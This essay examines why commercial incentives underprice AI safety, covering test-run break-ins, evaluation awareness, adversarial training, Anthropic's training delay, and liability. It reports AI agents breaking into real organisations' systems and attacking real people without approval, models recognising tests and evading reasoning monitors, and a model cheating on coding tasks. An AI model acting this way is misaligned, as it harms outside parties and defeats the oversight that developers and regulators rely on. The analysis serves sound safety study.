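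Commercial pressure gives developers at least some reason to stop models from inventing facts, because these errors often hurt paying customers, occur in today's models and can be found by testing a model on a list of factual questions. It gives developers little reason to reduce the risk that a future model will help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the victims would have no dealings with the developer, and the first few cases would do too much harm for anyone to wait and learn from them.

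### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, Anthropic reported on 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In three of them, a model broke into the systems of a real organisation. The exercises required the models to break into another machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the test environment of an outside company, Irregular, had left the models connected.

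Three in 141,006 is about one in 47,000. At that rate, the chance that a test of 1,000 runs would include no break-ins is:

(1 − 1/47,000)^1,000 ≈ 98%

A developer who ran such a test would almost certainly see no break-ins, yet a million runs under the same conditions would produce about 21. A developer can therefore learn little about a rare harm from a test of normal size. The tests ran without the protections against cyberattacks that Anthropic includes in its products, so this figure is not an estimate for Claude in ordinary use.

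Anthropic later found a fourth incident. To look for more, it searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. Anthropic found nothing else as serious. It judged that the models' behavior was misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

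The same month, Britain's AISI gave AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 access to the open internet for a routine cybersecurity test, with some safety filters off. This access was deliberate, so what happened can't be blamed on a faulty setup. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unapproved action by the agents against real people and organisations. AISI reported no resulting harm.

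AISI then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. The model attacked just as often. When researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often said that attacking would be harmful, so a developer who relied on its answers to moral questions would have been reassured.

In each of these cases, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the risk fell on people outside the company that built the model. Those people were not necessarily its customers, so they may have had no business to take elsewhere.

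### When a model recognizes the test

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 reports that Astra, the stronger of the two new models, showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make good test results harder to interpret.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time when it believes a situation is real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of its tests, the developer measures:

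0.5 × 10% = 5%

If the next version recognizes 90% of them, the developer measures:

0.1 × 10% = 1%

The measured rate has fallen by four-fifths, but customers would see no improvement. Real models are more complicated, and a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour. But the same problem affected AISI's replay, in which newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 and also wrote more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may be real, but the published rates do not show how much.

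AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for misalignment as still at an early stage. They have to establish what a model will do when it has the opportunity, whereas capability tests only have to establish what it can do.

A model does not always behave better when it thinks it is being tested. Claude broke into real systems partly because it treated them as part of an exercise. A model that assumes everything is a test could therefore behave well when a developer is checking its behaviour but badly in a real emergency that resembles a game.

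Fixing visible faults can make these risks easier to overlook. A company that has reduced its agents' cheating to about 1% on a public test has a better product, and its managers could easily conclude that its alignment methods work in general. Anthropic's experiment with a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks is a reason to doubt that conclusion, because RLHF corrected the model's behaviour in chat but not as an agent.

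### The price of resisting altered images

Developers had faced a safety measure with a clear cost and few paying customers years before these incidents. In 2013 researchers found that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the computer searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the model to label the altered image correctly:

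minimize the average of [max over δ of loss(x + δ, y)], with each pixel's change at most ε

Here x is the image, y is its correct label, δ is the change and ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel.

Madry and colleagues at MIT published the best-known version of adversarial training in 2017. On a standard set of small photographs, it raised accuracy on altered images from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.2% to 87.3%. Training was also slow, requiring about eight times as much computation, because the search for each altered image took seven steps.

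If a is the share of images that an attacker has altered, adversarial training gives better overall accuracy when:

87.3(1 − a) + 45.8a > 95.2(1 − a) + 3.5a

a > 7.9 / 50.2 ≈ 16%

Very few businesses expect attackers to alter one in six of their images. A company might still want the protection if a single successful attack could be very expensive, as with a self-driving car. But an attacker could often find an easier way to cause a crash. When Microsoft researchers interviewed 28 organisations for a 2020 study, 25 said they lacked the right tools to protect their machine learning systems from attack.

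By 2024, the best published models trained with this method classified about 94% of ordinary images and 74% of altered ones correctly on the same test, after training on many AI-generated images. Conventional training can exceed 99% on ordinary images, so the method still reduces accuracy on them, though by less than it once did.

For language models, the nearest equivalent to an altered image is a jailbreak, and developers do spend money on resisting those. They train models on attacks that testers have found, and some also run filters or classifiers alongside the model. These defenses leave most of the model's other skills intact, so they are easier to accept than an eight-point loss of accuracy. In autumn 2026, weaknesses in such defenses held back some of Anthropic's products.

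### Anthropic drops one commitment and accepts others

Anthropic could make no such compromise on its pledge to pause development if its safety measures fell behind, because the drawback was the delay itself. The company dropped the pledge in February 2026, citing competition. In July, 1,386 people at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement in which they described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace.

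Anthropic slowed down anyway. In November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, and would wait longer if its progress on safety was not good enough. The company wanted time to protect the weights (the model's learned parameters) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

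Amodei also announced an experimental policy under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Separately, the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough for them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei describing this pause as a costly delay, and adds that the company had limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The release pause probably sacrifices revenue most directly, because customers cannot buy an unreleased model.

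In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how these steps would affect the timing of dangerous AI. In the group's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

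Waiting periods have a larger effect if a company keeps to them the whole time AI is speeding up its own development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability. The table also includes the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
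|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days |

These figures are uncertain and come from a single model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They are still far short of the extra "year or two" that Amodei hoped a slower pace might provide. Gould and Bostock explain that researchers who cannot use the newest model keep using the previous one, which is only slightly worse.

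The value of the training delay does not depend only on the number of days, though. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal before a more dangerous model exists, the delay could be worthwhile even if that model arrives almost on schedule. Outsiders do not yet know whether Anthropic has used the time this way.

### Two readings of the delay

One reading is that a company can choose to accept delays and reassign staff for safety even when its customers have not asked for it. Anthropic delayed training by six weeks, which Amodei called substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others from the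 teams that build its models.

Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks before, closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have valued the caution or thought it would cost little. They may also have been reacting to rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which had circulated all weekend. But if caution does raise the share price, the delay is weaker evidence that the company will act against its own interests.

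Amodei argues that safety practices can benefit a company indirectly, by helping it recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says that after a few such conversations, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Competition for staff could therefore lead companies to address some risks that customers ignore. But job candidates can favor a company only for practices they can see from outside, and Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that some may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired.

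The less generous reading is that Anthropic markets its reputation for caution while building the technology it warns about. On November 18, the day before the company's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to build self-improving AI, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers cited the February removal of the pause commitments. They also objected that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

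The statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories included safety researchers, critics of AI hype and people who want AI built as fast as possible, so they can hardly have agreed on what a safe company would do. They also signed before Amodei announced the delay. The delay did not satisfy everyone who had wanted a slowdown. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural break between training runs. The public cannot find out, though the evaluators from METR and other organisations who now work inside the company may be able to.

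The facts support both readings. The pledge that Anthropic dropped was open-ended and could have made it fall behind its competitors. The commitments it accepted in November are mostly small or easy to reverse: a delay it can end at will, a pause on release until it is satisfied with its own classifiers, and a two-week experiment. The company has shown that it will accept setbacks it can absorb. It has also been open about how far it will go, since Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

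### What law, liability and agreement would have to supply

Liability addresses harm to outsiders most directly, because it raises s, the share of the damage that the developer bears. With the $50 million safeguard, the company would break even if courts made it pay for 5% of the damage instead of 2%. Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. The first cases have begun, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control.

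No court can collect more than a company has. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so even the loss of the entire company would cover only 15% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. The threat of that loss would still be a powerful incentive if its managers believed the catastrophe was likely. But liability has a greater weakness: it depends on the company's own estimate of the probability, which may be far too low for an accident that has never happened or a fault that its tests have missed. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability alone is not enough.

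Better information would have to come from people whose pay does not depend on the model's release. Amodei's proposed legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators with roughly an employee's access, and disclosure of serious incidents by companies. Lifland supports all of these requirements. Six companies made voluntary safety commitments in September by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but a company can abandon such commitments when they become expensive.

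Only a rule that also binds competitors can remove the disadvantage of slowing down first. Amodei favors a law that would block the training or deployment of more capable models until safety and security had improved enough. He prefers this to limits on computing power because it gives companies a reason to develop safer technology. Companies would have to meet safety requirements to sell their products, so even a measure that customers did not care about could pay for itself.

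It is difficult to decide when a model is safe enough, because models increasingly recognize the tests used to assess them. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, which a regulator could check without judging what a model would do. He also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown that long would probably need an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research first, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate that agreement.
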